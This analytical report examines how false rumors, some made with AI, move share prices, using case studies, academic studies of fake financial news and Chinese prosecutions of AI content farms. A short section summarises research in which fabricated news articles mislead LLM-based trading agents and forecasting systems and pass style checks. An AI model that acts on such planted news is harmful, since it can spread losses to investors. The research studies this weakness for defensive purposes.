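Part of the gain, however, came from a rise in the wider market. National Business Daily's *东鹏饮料涨超7%* (2026) appeared alongside a report that funds tracking large mainland companies had risen more than 1.5 percent. East Money's *大消费板块持续反弹 东鹏饮料等多股涨停* (2026) describes a rally across food, retail and personal care shares, several of which had reached their daily limits before Eastroc did. If the rally accounted for 3 of the 10 percentage points, the remaining 7 would still be an extreme one-day move.

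The 10 percent daily limit on price rises makes the rebound harder to measure. Buyers who would have paid 125 or 130 yuan can bid no more than 121.99, so their higher valuations go unrecorded and the measured rebound is a minimum. The limit can also make a recovery look slower than it is. A share that loses 8.1 percent can recover in a single day, because it needs to rise only 8.8 percent. After a loss of more than 9.1 percent, it needs to rise more than 10 percent, which takes at least two days however quickly investors change their minds.

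Hong Kong has no daily limit of this kind, so Eastroc's share price there hints at how far the Shanghai shares might have risen without one. National Business Daily reports that the Hong Kong shares were up 7.28 percent at HK$112 at 14:43 on Monday. That was about HK$3 above their price before the video, if their earlier fall was only slightly more than 4 percent. They did not reach 10 percent even without a limit, so the Shanghai rule probably did not prevent a much larger jump, although the two markets have different investors and the Hong Kong shares had fallen less. Terry gives HK$112.40 as the close on a later Wednesday, so the rebound did not fade immediately.

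The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the police notice worked and the denial did not. Eastroc's shares fell at Monday's opening, although investors had had a full day and two nights to read the denial. East Money reported the shares at the limit at 13:14, 14 minutes after the exchange's lunch break ended. Zhu Danpeng, vice president of a food safety association in Guangdong, told Yicai that markets responded immediately and positively to the detention.

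But the shares were already rising before the notice, perhaps because more investors had seen Zhang's original footage, or because of the rally in consumer shares. Nobody traded between the footage and the denial, so their effects cannot be separated. The notice may also have worked only because the footage had prepared people to believe it. Researchers would need many cases in which the corrections came in different orders, during trading hours, to separate the effects of the footage, the denial and the notice.

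The rebound did not last through the autumn. Gelonghui's *高位回撤近60%，能量饮料之王何时见底？* (2026) found the Shanghai shares nearly 60 percent below their 2025 peak of 256.86 yuan in late October. That implies a price of about 105 yuan, lower than on the worst day of the rumor. Gelonghui attributes the slide to slower growth in the main energy drink and new competition for Eastroc's electrolyte drink, whose growth fell from 119 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in the first half of 2026. The rumor may have done some lasting damage to the brand, but its effect on the share price cannot be separated from that of the other bad news.

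### iFlytek and the article a chatbot may have written

An earlier Chinese case involved text instead of video. On May 24, 2023, shares in iFlytek, a Shenzhen-listed speech recognition and AI company, fell by more than 9 percent around midday and then closed 4.26 percent down, at 56.57 yuan. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article* reports that private investors blamed the fall on an online article accusing the company of illegally collecting users' information for its AI research. The investors told iFlytek that the article had turned out to be AI-generated, and the company agreed.

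The share price recovered about half of its fall within hours, then the recovery more or less stopped. Working back from Wednesday's percentage change gives a price of about 59.09 yuan before the fall. The shares closed at 56.63 yuan on Friday, still 4.2 percent below that price two days after the company had publicly rejected the article.

iFlytek's 4.26 percent fall could be a lasting effect of the rumor, or the rumor may not have caused it. The main evidence for the link is that investors suggested it and the company accepted it. A company whose shares have just dropped has an obvious reason to blame a fake article. iFlytek's shares had also risen by more than 70 percent since January, and shares that climb so fast often fall on some days without any rumor. If their daily volatility was 3 percent, a fall of 4.26 percent would be well within the normal range.

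Whether AI wrote the article is also uncertain. iFlytek did not name the chatbot. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash* states that the text reportedly came from a language model made by Baidu, a competitor in AI, and that the two companies argued about it in public. The OECD entry is itself AI-generated, and it dates the event to 2024, a year late. The case often appears in lists of AI-driven crashes, but there is little evidence that AI wrote the article or that the article caused the crash.

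### False emergencies

Two days before iFlytek's fall, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter from an account with a verification badge, and some news organizations repeated it. Money magazine's *AI and fake tweets* reports that the S&P 500 then fell about 0.3 percent and, citing the Associated Press, that gold and US government bonds rose slightly at the same time. The local fire department denied the explosion in less than half an hour, and share prices had recovered within minutes.

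The image appears to be AI-made, and its link to the price is more convincing than in iFlytek's case. Shares, gold and bonds all moved as one would expect if investors feared an attack. But a fall of 0.3 percent is ordinary for an index, and the connection is believable because the fall came so soon after the picture. The case shows how fast a market can react to a fake picture, but since the rumor did not concern a company, it is little guide to how far a single firm's shares would fall.

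Ten years earlier, a false report of an emergency, made without AI, had a larger effect. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1 percent within about three minutes, a paper loss of $136 billion. The AP and the White House denied the story almost immediately, and the index recovered a few minutes later.

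The hackers needed only one sentence because it appeared to come from a news agency that investors and trading programs relied on. The Pentagon picture had better visual evidence but a weaker source, and the market moved about a third as much. Two events cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that the apparent source of a fake can matter more than how realistic it is.

### Forged announcements

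Most of the older company hoaxes also worked by impersonating a trusted source. In January 2013 the environmental activist Jonathan Moylan sent Australian journalists a press release that seemed to come from the bank ANZ, saying it was withdrawing its funding for a new Whitehaven Coal project. Several outlets reported it, and Whitehaven's share price fell by more than 8 percent, a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Money magazine. The price recovered the same day, after journalists discovered the hoax.

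The drug maker Eli Lilly is a more famous but less clear example. On November 10, 2022, someone with a paid Twitter verification badge impersonated the company and announced that insulin was now free. Money magazine reports that the share price fell 4.5 percent, from $368.72 that day to $352.30 the next, and recovered in the following weeks.

Most of the fall in Eli Lilly's share price came a day after the impostor's post, when the correction was already public. The impostor posted while the stock market was open, and the company apologized for the "misleading message" that same afternoon. If investors had believed that Eli Lilly was about to give away one of its main products, they should have sold within minutes, as they did with Emulex. Perhaps they were reacting to the argument about insulin prices that the joke set off, which would be a real effect that no correction could stop. Or they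 may have sold for unrelated reasons. A study of the event would at least have to check what other drug makers' shares did on November 11.

### An old article about United Airlines

In the case with the deepest fall, the rumor came from a real but old article. In September 2008, a 2002 Chicago Tribune article about United Airlines' bankruptcy appeared on a Florida newspaper's website without its original date. Google's automatic news service picked it up as new, and a headline about it then reached traders through Bloomberg. Shares of United's parent company fell by up to 76 percent in a few minutes, before Nasdaq halted trading in them. After the company denied the story and trading resumed, the shares closed 11.2 percent below the previous day's price.

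*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) measured the remaining loss by comparing United's actual share price with the price predicted by a simple model of how the shares usually moved. After three trading sessions, the shares were still more than two standard deviations below the predicted price. They came within one standard deviation of it during the sixth session and reached it on the seventh day. Other large airlines' shares also stayed low for a while, although the story was not about them.

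Of these cases, this one provides the best evidence that a completely disproved story can hold a share price down for days. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench tested several explanations for the slow recovery and found support for none. The mistake may have reminded investors how likely an airline was to go bankrupt in 2008, which would also explain why its rivals' shares fell.

The exact day of the recovery is somewhat uncertain. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on September 15, a week after the false story, so the final sessions of the recovery took place in one of the most volatile markets in decades. A model based on calmer months can easily go wrong under such conditions, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu showed for other events of that autumn. The shortfall after three sessions is more reliable because those sessions came before Lehman's collapse.

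### The cases side by side

The times in the table start when the rumor first spread widely.

| Case | Largest fall | Time to the low | Time to the correction | Time to recovery | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastroc, 2026 (AI) | 8.1%, by closing prices | 4 days | 5 days | 7 days | None on June 29 |
| iFlytek, 2023 (reportedly AI) | Over 9% | Hours | Same day | Not within 2 days | 4.2% after 2 days |
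| Pentagon image, 2023 (apparently AI) | 0.3% of the S&P 500 | Minutes | Under half an hour | Minutes | None |
| Eli Lilly, 2022 | 4.5%, by closing prices | 1 day | Hours | Weeks | None after some weeks |
| AP account, 2013 | Almost 1% of the S&P 500 | About 3 minutes | Minutes | Minutes | None |
| Whitehaven, 2013 | Over 8% | Under an hour | Same day | Same day | Little or none |
| United Airlines, 2008 | 76% | Minutes | Same day | About 7 trading days | 11.2% at that day's close |
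| Emulex, 2000 | 59% | 16 minutes | Same day | Same day | None at the close |

Five of the eight share prices recovered fully within a week, which supports the view that market losses are mostly brief. The exceptions were United, iFlytek and Eli Lilly. Investors already doubted United's survival, and the effect of a false story may last longer when it matches a real worry. For iFlytek and Eli Lilly, the simplest explanation for the slow recovery may be that the rumor caused only part of the fall.

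The table is biased toward quick recoveries. A story gets onto a list of hoaxes only after someone has disproved it, and prices recover fastest from the stories that are easiest to disprove. A false claim about how a company treats its suppliers might lower the share price for years without anyone listing it as a hoax.

Share prices did not fall notably further or faster in the AI cases than in the others. The two largest falls by far came from a forged press release and from a genuine article with its date missing. Three AI cases, one of them doubtful, are too few to show much about what AI will do in future.

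### Why some prices fall in minutes and others over days

How fast a share price falls depends largely on where the story first appears. The Emulex and United stories reached professional traders directly through services they used to make decisions, and some of those traders had programs that reacted to headlines. The Eastroc video began as entertainment on social media. It had to spread among viewers, be widely discussed and worry enough shareholders before it could move the price.

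A rumor's content also affects how quickly a share price falls. A bankruptcy or an accounting investigation has an immediate and fairly obvious effect on a share's value, but it's much less clear how much a share should lose when a drink company's founder prefers another drink. Investors had to guess how consumers would react, and those who were unsure could wait to see what others did. Caixin Global suggests that the video was convincing because many people already worried about sugar in energy drinks. A half-liter bottle of Eastroc's main product contains 66.5 grams, more than twice the 25 grams a day that the Chinese Nutrition Society recommends as a limit.

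Some stories are also easier to check than others. Anyone near the Pentagon could see that it was not on fire, and ANZ could say at once whether it had withdrawn a loan. But a private remark at a dinner leaves no public record, and a denial from Eastroc was not enough because a company would deny such a story whether or not it was true. Someone with the original recording had to disprove it.

Trading rules also affect how fast prices fall. Nasdaq can halt trading in a share while the company responds, which is how the falls in Emulex and United ended. In Shanghai, a share like Eastroc's cannot fall more than 10 percent in a day, so even a rumor of bankruptcy would need nine trading days to cut its price by 60 percent. This limit gives the company more time to respond, and it means a slow fall in Shanghai may reflect as much panic as a sudden one in New York.

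These differences determine how much a quick rebuttal could have achieved. Emulex's shares, and the S&P 500 after the AP hack, reached their lows faster than any press office could have checked the story and published an answer. Eastroc had much more time. Its shares fell on four trading days before it issued a denial, and the recording that disproved the video had existed since April. If Zhang had released that recording on Tuesday morning, investors would have had it before most of the fall.

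## What studies of many false stories find about share prices

Hoaxes usually become famous because they moved share prices a lot, so they don't show the typical effect of a false story. Several groups of researchers have collected hundreds of false stories, including ones that had no effect, and measured the average effect on share prices. Most of these stories were written by people before 2020, so the results apply to AI-generated rumors only if investors react to them in the same way.

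### Paid praise for small companies

The stories in this research that are best proven to be false praised the companies they were about. A public relations firm offered Rick Pearson, a regular writer for the investment website Seeking Alpha, money to promote certain shares without disclosing the payment. Pearson went undercover, identified more than a hundred such articles by other writers and gave the evidence to the SEC. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) found that the fraudulent articles increased share prices and trading by retail investors (individuals trading with their own money).

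An earlier draft, *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019), describes the sample in more detail. The sample contains 171 fake articles by 20 writers about 47 listed firms, and 334 other articles by the same writers with no sign of payment or falsehood. An article counts as fake if the writer took undisclosed payment and knew the claims were wrong, even if they later turned out to be partly true.

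One article promoted a new way of delivering drugs developed by the company Biozone. According to the SEC, Biozone had abandoned the technology more than a year earlier, and the co-founder who paid for the promotion knew this. Trading rose from about 1,100 shares the day before the article to over 4.5 million the day after.

Prices took months to rise and longer to fall back. The 2019 draft compares returns after fake articles with returns after genuine ones, for firms smaller than 90 percent of those on the New York Stock Exchange. Its introduction reports a gain of 8 percent over six months, which became a loss of 2.5 percent after a year. Its results section reports a peak gain of 13 percent after about 60 days and a final loss of 5 percent. The draft does not explain why the figures differ, but in both sections the gain turns into a loss.

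The drafts also differ on larger firms. In *Fake News in Financial Markets* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2017), the shares of mid-size firms permanently lost 4 percent and those of large firms were unaffected. In the 2019 draft, the proven sample has no large firms, and the shares of all but the smallest firms kept falling for a year. The abstract of the published article reports only that prices rose. The result for mid-size firms is therefore much less certain than the temporary rise for small ones.

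A firm can make money from paid articles that praise it. Shares in Galena Biopharma, the first company in the case, rose from about $2 to over $7 between the summer of 2013 and January 2014, while at least twelve such articles appeared. The company raised $32.6 million by selling new shares, and seven insiders sold over $16 million of their own. The price later fell back to $2, so investors who had bought at the inflated price lost money, but the company kept what it had raised.

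Researchers disagree about whether investors reacted more to the fake articles than to genuine ones. Kogan and colleagues found that trading volume rose about 50 percent more after a fake article than after a genuine one. Clarke, Chen and colleagues also studied Seeking Alpha articles from an SEC crackdown in *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* (2021). They found that the fakes attracted more attention than genuine articles, but that volume rose less and prices moved less after the fakes. They conclude that the market "appears to price fake news correctly."

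The choice of genuine articles for comparison may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2019 draft, an average of 17 analysts followed the firms in the genuine articles, compared with 7 for the firms in the fakes. Articles, whether true or false, affect trading much more in small firms. Volume rose 81 percent after articles about the smallest firms and 8 percent after articles about the largest. Some of the extra reaction to the fakes may therefore be due to firm size. Kogan and colleagues also point out that the SEC tends to prosecute the cases that moved the market most.

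### Hoaxes about large companies

False stories that outsiders make up about well-known companies are more like the Eastroc rumor. *Does fake news impact stock returns?* (Arcuri, Gandolfi and Russo, 2023) examines 149 stories from 2007 to 2019 that the fact-checking websites Snopes, PolitiFact and Pagella Politica had rated false. The stories were about 77 listed companies in the US and Europe, and 111 of them were negative. The sample excludes stories that coincided with other major news, such as earnings announcements.

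The table gives the average abnormal return after the negative stories. The ranges are calculated from the averages and test statistics in the paper.

| Trading days after publication | Average cumulative abnormal return | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.77% | −3.00% to −0.53% |
| 3 | −1.67% | −3.00% to −0.34% |
| 5 | −1.12% | −2.53% to +0.29% |
| 10 | −1.03% | −2.89% to +0.82% |

The fall after one day is fairly solid evidence that false stories can lower the share prices of large companies. The median company in the sample was worth roughly $25 billion in the later years, so a fall of 1.77 percent would reduce its market value by about $440 million. That percentage fall is far smaller than Eastroc's 8 percent or Emulex's 59 percent.

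Arcuri and colleagues' conclusion that the reaction to negative stories disappears in less than a week is stronger than their numbers support. The average loss after ten days was still almost three-fifths of the loss after one day. The result stopped being statistically significant partly because prices partly recovered and partly because each extra day added noise. The range for the ten-day loss includes both a full recovery and a loss larger than the one-day loss.

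The tests were also lenient because they checked for a price change in only one direction. At the stricter threshold of 1.96 used for the invented drinks company, the one-day result passes both of the paper's tests, the three-day result passes one, and the later results pass neither.

Shares had gained an average of 1.25 percent one day after the 25 positive stories. But the same shares had fallen 4 percent over the five days before publication, so the gain may have been an ordinary rebound. Shares fell about as much after negative stories that began on social media (an average of 1.7 percent after one day) as after those that began in newspapers or on news wires (2.0 percent).

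Financial companies did worst. With other characteristics held constant, their abnormal returns were about nine percentage points lower than those of service companies. Only 12 of the stories were about financial companies, so the size of this gap is very uncertain. Still, the run on Metro Bank shows why false stories might hurt banks more than other firms.

Using fact-checks to find false stories avoids selecting them by how far a share price fell, but the sample is still not random, because fact-checkers have limited time and tend to pick claims that are already spreading. The average effect of all false stories about companies, including the many that almost nobody reads, is therefore probably smaller than 1.77 percent.

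### Attacks by people who bet on a fall

Some attackers sell a company's shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In 2018 a writer using the name Rota Fortunae claimed on Seeking Alpha that the real estate company Farmland Partners might have made up "310% of 2017 earnings" and was at risk of insolvency. The company called the claims false and misleading, but its share price fell by about 40 percent. The people behind the article had taken short positions before it appeared. *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (Liu and Moss, 2022) reports that the company sued and won after three years in court.

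The case shows how much a single article can lower a small company's share price, but Liu and Moss use it as an illustration and do not measure how long the fall lasted. Mitts found sharp price reversals after 1,720 pseudonymous attacks, which is better evidence of how long such falls last. But some of those attacks may have been accurate, and investors have no reason to bid a price back up after a true accusation.

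Liu and Moss's data also give some support to the objection that earnings announcements caused the pattern Mitts found. The number of fake articles peaks the day before a company announces its earnings and returns to normal within two days of the announcement. Genuine articles peak the day after and stay frequent for eight days. If attacks also peak just before earnings announcements, many of the rebounds will come just as investors learn the results. Good earnings could then raise the price even if nobody had believed the attack. They might also raise it by disproving the attack, and daily prices alone can't separate the two explanations.

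The same timing is the main evidence for Moss's remark that fake news loses its influence once a company publishes its earnings. It shows that writers prefer to publish before investors can check their claims, but not that a price that has already fallen recovers when the earnings come out. Liu and Moss left articles published within two days of an earnings announcement out of their tests of market reactions. It is plausible that a false claim about a company's finances can last three months at most, but they did not test this.

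### Stories that software labels as false

Proven fakes are rare, so some researchers use software to find more. Kogan and colleagues used a program that scores writing for signs of deception. Dishonest writers tend to use "I" less often, give fewer details of time and place, and use more words such as "could" and "would." The researchers used the proven fakes to convert each score into a probability that an article is fake. They then applied the method to 203,545 articles on Seeking Alpha and 147,916 on Motley Fool, a similar website, and labeled an article fake if the probability was over 20 percent.

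On the proven sample, the software labeled 18 articles as fake and was right about 17 of them, but it missed the other 154 fakes. Its fake labels would be less reliable across Seeking Alpha as a whole, where an estimated 2.8 percent of articles are fake, compared with a third of the sample. Of 100,000 articles, 2,800 would be fake, and the software would catch about 280 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 0.3 percent of the 97,200 genuine articles, or roughly 290, so about half the articles it labeled fake would be genuine. This is consistent with the draft's own figures, in which the articles labeled fake have an average 45 percent probability of being fake.

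This many wrong labels make the effect of fake news look smaller than it is. For the smallest firms, prices rose by about 5 percent over six months after articles labeled fake, compared with those labeled genuine, and then returned to their original level. If only 45 percent of the articles labeled fake really were, and the rest had no unusual effect, the true fakes would have raised prices by about 11 percent, which is within the range of 8 to 13 percent for the proven fakes. The two results may therefore agree better than they seem to, although the SEC's preference for dramatic cases could also explain the gap.

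Liu and Moss applied the same method to Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018. Their final sample had 125,475 articles, 2.5 percent of them labeled fake. They measured trading volume and price volatility over three days, but not whether the price rose or fell, so their results cannot show whether prices reversed.

Liu and Moss found that investors react less to fake articles about companies with clearer accounts. When annual reports were one standard deviation more readable, volatility after a fake article was 23 percent lower and trading volume was 6 percent lower. More frequent management forecasts were associated with 16 percent lower volatility but had only a weak link to trading volume. Companies that communicate clearly may also be safer in other ways, although Liu and Moss adjusted for size, past performance and several other differences. In the published version of the paper, Liu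 and Moss (2025) also report that writers of fake news are less likely to target companies with better accounting information.

Two other studies used machine learning to build larger collections of false stories. *The ripple effect* (Fedorova, Ledyaeva and Stepanov, 2026) related the number of fake news items about a company to its short-term returns. Negative fake news had a significant effect, which was stronger in periods of market uncertainty and for illiquid shares, which are hard to trade without moving the price. This fits the slow recovery of United Airlines' shares in 2008.

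In *Fake News and Market Volatility*, Abdollahi found that real news had a substantial and lasting effect on volatility, while fake news had a smaller, temporary one. He concluded that investors quickly tell the two apart. The study supports the view that the damage is brief, but it didn't measure price levels. If a share drops 5 percent on Monday and stays there, it is volatile for only one day, but its owners still bear the full loss. Mislabeled articles could also make the effect of fake news look weaker than it was.

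### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from whether the false story is positive or negative. The gains from paid promotion lasted for months, whereas prices fell within a day of a negative hoax and may have started to recover within a week. Promoters kept publishing, as with Galena's twelve articles, while a hoax is often a single event. A price that is too high is also harder to correct than one that is too low. Anyone with cash can buy a share that has fallen too far, but investors who think a share is too expensive can profit only by selling it short, and shares of a tiny company can be hard to borrow. The slow reversals after paid promotion are therefore a poor guide to how long a negative hoax will hold a price down.

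Company size also matters, though perhaps less than the early studies suggested. A small company has fewer analysts to check a claim and fewer large investors ready to buy when the price drops. The finding by Fedorova and colleagues on illiquid shares is consistent with this. In their 2019 draft, Kogan and colleagues found that fake articles had no effect on larger firms' share prices when software labeled the articles. But half of those labels were probably wrong, which would make a small effect hard to detect.

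The 77 companies studied by Arcuri and colleagues were mostly very large, and their shares fell anyway. The larger ones seemed to suffer less, but this relationship was statistically significant in only some of the tests. Arcuri and colleagues suggest that their companies were thousands of times bigger than those in the earlier research, citing an average market value of only $7.4 million for the 47 companies in the proven fakes. That figure is probably in the wrong units, because it would make all 47 companies together worth about $350 million, which is roughly what Galena alone was worth before the promotion.

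The studies also disagree about which investors react to false stories. The effects of paid promotion were strongest where retail investors owned more of the company, but Arcuri and colleagues found no evidence that having more institutional shareholders protected a company from a hoax. Professional investors may be good at ignoring an article that praises an obscure drug company, yet they may sell on a rumor about a famous brand, even if they do not believe it, because they expect customers or other investors to believe it.

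The software learned to detect fakes from a sample of paid promotional articles, 81 percent of which were about healthcare firms. Nobody in these studies tested it on proven attacks. It could give a high honesty score to a short seller's false article full of exact dates and figures, and so miss the kind of false story that does companies the most harm.

### The cost to true news

False stories can also affect companies that nobody lied about, because readers who learn that a website has published fakes may stop trusting its other articles. In February and March 2014, journalists exposed the paid articles about Galena, and the company disclosed that the SEC was investigating. Kogan and colleagues found that after the news came out, retail investors traded less than before in response to all articles on these websites, including genuine ones. For small firms, volume fell by 23.5 percent and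 price volatility by 1.3 percent.

The 2019 draft reports a larger drop for the smallest firms, 35 percent, so the exact size depends on the method. It also reports a drop of 11.7 percent for large firms, although none of the articles in the SEC's investigation were about large firms. Trading in response to articles from Motley Fool, which had no part in the scandal, also fell.

A general slowdown in trading is an unlikely explanation, because investors reacted to newspaper articles, press releases and company filings about as much as before the scandal. Readers' comments suggest that distrust was the cause. Commenters wrote "fake" and "fraud" more often after the scandal. But both before and after it, they were no more likely to use those words under fake articles than under genuine ones. They were less likely to call the fakes "wrong." Readers had learned that fakes existed but could not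 identify them, so they discounted genuine articles too. They discounted articles less when the author had many followers or when the article discussed earnings, which readers could check.

This evidence comes from only one scandal, and something else may have changed on these websites at the same time. It is also unclear how much the distrust cost the companies. If investors ignore a true article about a small company's new product, the share price may take longer to reflect the news, and the company may find it harder to attract investors. But skeptical readers are also less likely to panic over the next false story.

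AI could strengthen both effects. If readers start to assume that any article or video may be fake, honest companies will find it harder to be believed, including when they rebut false stories. Kogan and colleagues' results suggest that small companies would lose the most, because fewer newspapers and analysts cover them.

### Which view the evidence supports

These studies mostly suggest that the damage to share prices is brief. Prices fall by about 2 percent on average after a hoax about a large company, then usually move back toward their earlier level. The huge drops in the famous cases are exceptions. It is still partly a guess that the damage is brief, because the best study of negative hoaxes does not establish whether the price had recovered after ten days.

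The studies give less support to the view that the damage is large and growing. They show that false stories can move prices, but not that each story now does more damage than it used to. Liu and Moss found more fake articles from 2014 onward, but also a peak from 2007 to 2009, long before generative AI. The studies barely test the third view, that the worst harm occurs where few people measure it, because every company in them had listed shares. The loss of trust in true news does fit that view, since no estimate based on the target's share price would include it.

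A larger sample could settle whether prices recover. The ten-day returns in the study by Arcuri and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 10 percent per story. With that much variation, researchers would need about 780 negative stories, seven times as many as that study had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting loss of 1 percent. They would have to choose the stories without looking at the share price, confirm that each was false, and record when it first appeared and when the company responded.

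To learn what AI changes, researchers would also need to know which false stories people made with AI, and compare them to human-made stories with similar claims about similar companies. Otherwise, a larger average fall in share prices after the AI-made stories might only mean that people had used AI to attack weaker companies or make more alarming claims.

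## Whether AI makes false rumors more damaging

AI could increase the total damage from false rumors by making each rumor more harmful, or by making rumors so cheap to produce that there are many more of them. The two effects are easy to confuse because both would lead to more reports of companies in trouble over AI fakes. Testing the first requires comparing how people react to AI-made and human-made stories, while testing the second requires finding out what happens to the extra stories, above all whether anyone reads them.

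### How markets react to AI-like writing

Proven AI-made fakes about listed companies are scarce, so Ng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Market reactions to deceptive language in fake news*, studied ordinary financial news instead. They took a model trained to recognize deceptive language in various kinds of fake news and applied it to articles about S&P 500 companies, a technique called transfer learning. The model gave each article a "veracity style score" for how closely its wording matched that of typical human-made or AI-made fakes.

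Abnormal trading volume and absolute abnormal returns were higher when articles read more like AI-made fakes and lower when they read more like human-made fakes. Absolute returns count a 3 percent rise and a 3 percent fall equally. Ng and colleagues see a risk that markets fail to identify deception written by AI.

Their explanation draws on language expectancy theory, which holds that readers expect a certain kind of language from each source and that breaking those expectations makes a message more or less persuasive. People may write differently when they lie. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes a University of Birmingham study of Jayson Blair, a New York Times journalist who lost his job in 2003 for making up news. Blair wrote mostly in the present tense when lying and in the past tense when telling the truth, and his false articles were more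 informal. A language model that has learned to write like a news agency might not show such differences.

The study by Ng and colleagues comes closer than the earlier studies to directly comparing AI-made and human-made stories, but it measures style in ordinary news, most of which is presumably true. Journalists may use AI to draft accurate articles, and press officers may use it to polish genuine announcements. Some of the articles with AI-like wording could be formulaic earnings summaries, which investors trade on heavily because of the earnings rather than the wording. Because absolute returns measure only the size of price changes, the result also does not show whether prices fell after AI-like articles or later recovered.

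AI-written text may also appear because investors are already excited. The finance professor David Hirshleifer and colleagues found that on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets, AI use in posts tended to rise after surges in buying by retail investors, and higher trading volume and volatility followed. If the same happens with news articles, AI-like style would be correlated with heavy trading even if nobody reacted to the style. On another investor website, AI-written articles seemed to help investors. The articles' tone predicted returns, users disagreed less, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed.

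The result for human-like style fits Clarke and colleagues' finding that prices and trading volume moved less after paid fake articles than after genuine ones. The result for AI-like style is only weak evidence that AI-made fakes do more harm. A better test would show two groups of investors the same false claim, with one group's version written by a person and the other's by a language model, and compare how much each group sells.

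### Whether better fakes fool more people

An AI-made fake does more harm than a human-made one only if it persuades people who would have doubted the human version. With written stories, smoother prose may not fool many more readers, because readers of Seeking Alpha already could not pick out fake articles that people had been paid to write.

Few people could fake a convincing video before AI. In February 2026 a video spread in China that seemed to show a delivery rider putting spilled noodles back in their container to deliver them. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that the original poster had labeled the video as AI-generated. A man surnamed Liu cropped out the label and reposted the video, and two other people added false comments, one of them claiming to have done the same thing on the job. According to police, viewers blamed the delivery company. The case suggests realistic video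 can mislead people who would have ignored a written joke. However, the false comments also helped mislead viewers, and nobody tested how they would have reacted with the label in place.

AI can also make a story worse by accident. Yan Hao, a police officer in Shanghai, gave Huanqiu the example of electric car fires. The original report may say that a battery leaked and caught fire after a collision. The AI rewrite leaves out the collision, so the car appears to have caught fire during normal driving. That is much more alarming to potential buyers, and the person running the software may not notice the change.

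### When the reader is a machine

AI systems that trade on the news could make a false story more damaging, whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) fed invented events, such as a chief executive's overnight arrest, to a trading agent based on a language model. Over more than 10,000 decisions about 15 shares, these attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 14 percent for attacks aimed at the agent's controls. The agent responded to signs of credibility that genuine news also has. The experiment simulated trading on historical prices, so it did not measure how far a real share would have fallen.

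*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that one fake article could change the predictions of AI forecasting systems, in a test that included questions about share returns over one or five days. The researchers compared each fake with 200 genuine passages on eight features of style, including sentence length and the number of quotations and numerals. They had a fake that passed this and their other checks for 38 of 48 companies. A style score like the one Ng and colleagues used might miss such articles.

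Neither paper shows that AI-written fakes do more damage than human-written ones. A person can write one plausible article, as Mark Jakob did about Emulex, and trading programs were already reacting to headlines in 2008. The new danger is that many investors might use similar models, which could lead them all to sell on the same false story at once.

### What a false article earns its maker

The evidence that AI makes false stories cheaper to produce is much stronger. On March 5, 2026, police in Shanghai's Jiading district solved a case against two people, surnamed Liang and Guo, who had mass-produced false articles about automakers. Many claimed that sales were falling, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). A later Internet Info Agency report names Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo among the companies that complained to the police. It also says that Liang and Guo ran more than 4,000 accounts from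 five computers and three virtual servers, and that their software could write over 100 articles in five minutes.

Huanqiu reports that Liang and Guo made money from the rewards platforms paid for original articles. They collected controversial topics about automakers, had AI rewrite existing articles on those topics, and posted the results between 1 and 6 a.m., when platforms checked less. Platforms paid the rewards only to new users, so Liang and Guo obtained accounts through illegal channels and abandoned each one when its rewards shrank.

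By the time of their arrest they had posted about 700,000 times, drawn 80 million views and made just over 80,000 yuan, or about $11,000:

80,000 yuan ÷ 700,000 postings ≈ 0.11 yuan per posting

That is less than two US cents. It comes to 1 yuan per thousand views and about 20 yuan per account. At the reported speed, the software could have written 700,000 separate articles by running continuously for 24 days. It probably wrote fewer, because the Chinese figure counts postings, so an article posted on ten accounts would count ten times.

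The people behind the Jinzhong case in Shanxi province earned more. Police there began investigating in April 2026, after Xiaomi complained about accounts using AI to mass-produce negative articles about it. iFeng Tech's *山西晋中网安破获新型网络水军案* (2026) reports that three people had registered more than 90 small businesses since July 2024 and used them to set up over 50 agencies for managing social media accounts. The linked accounts brought in over 1.6 million yuan from the platform, of which the three made more than 500,000. The accounts earned this money from false stories about various companies and news events, so only part of it came from attacks on Xiaomi.

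| | Shanghai | Jinzhong |
|---|---|---|
| People accused | 2 | 3 |
| Accounts | Over 4,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Postings | About 700,000 | Not given |
| Views | 80 million | Not given |
| Makers' gain | Over 80,000 yuan | Over 500,000 yuan |
| Gain per account | About 20 yuan | About 56 yuan |

AI has made the writing so cheap that buying accounts may now be one of the largest costs. Shanxi Daily's *小米公司报案山西斩断AI洗稿黑产* (2026) reports that the Jinzhong group bought more than 7,000 accounts for 20 to 50 yuan each. That adds up to 140,000 to 350,000 yuan. At the same prices, the accounts in Shanghai would have cost 80,000 to 200,000 yuan, at least as much as the 80,000 yuan Liang and Guo reportedly made. Either they paid less per account, or the 80,000 yuan was their profit.

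The sum was also modest in a third case, at over 340,000 yuan, according to iFeng Tech's *西安警方打掉AI造谣团伙* (2026). Police in Xi'an caught 14 people and three agencies that had used AI to make false videos and posts about Xiaomi. The agencies assigned these to accounts at random and published them in bulk.

### What the targets lost

No police or company statement about these three campaigns gives a measured loss to a target. Xiaomi's statement of August 25, 2026 lists the cases and the makers' profits but no figure for its own losses. NIO said it would sue over the Shanghai campaign to recover its economic losses, according to Internet Info Agency, which gives no amount. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* lists the Shanghai case as causing economic harm, but its AI-generated summary gives no figure.

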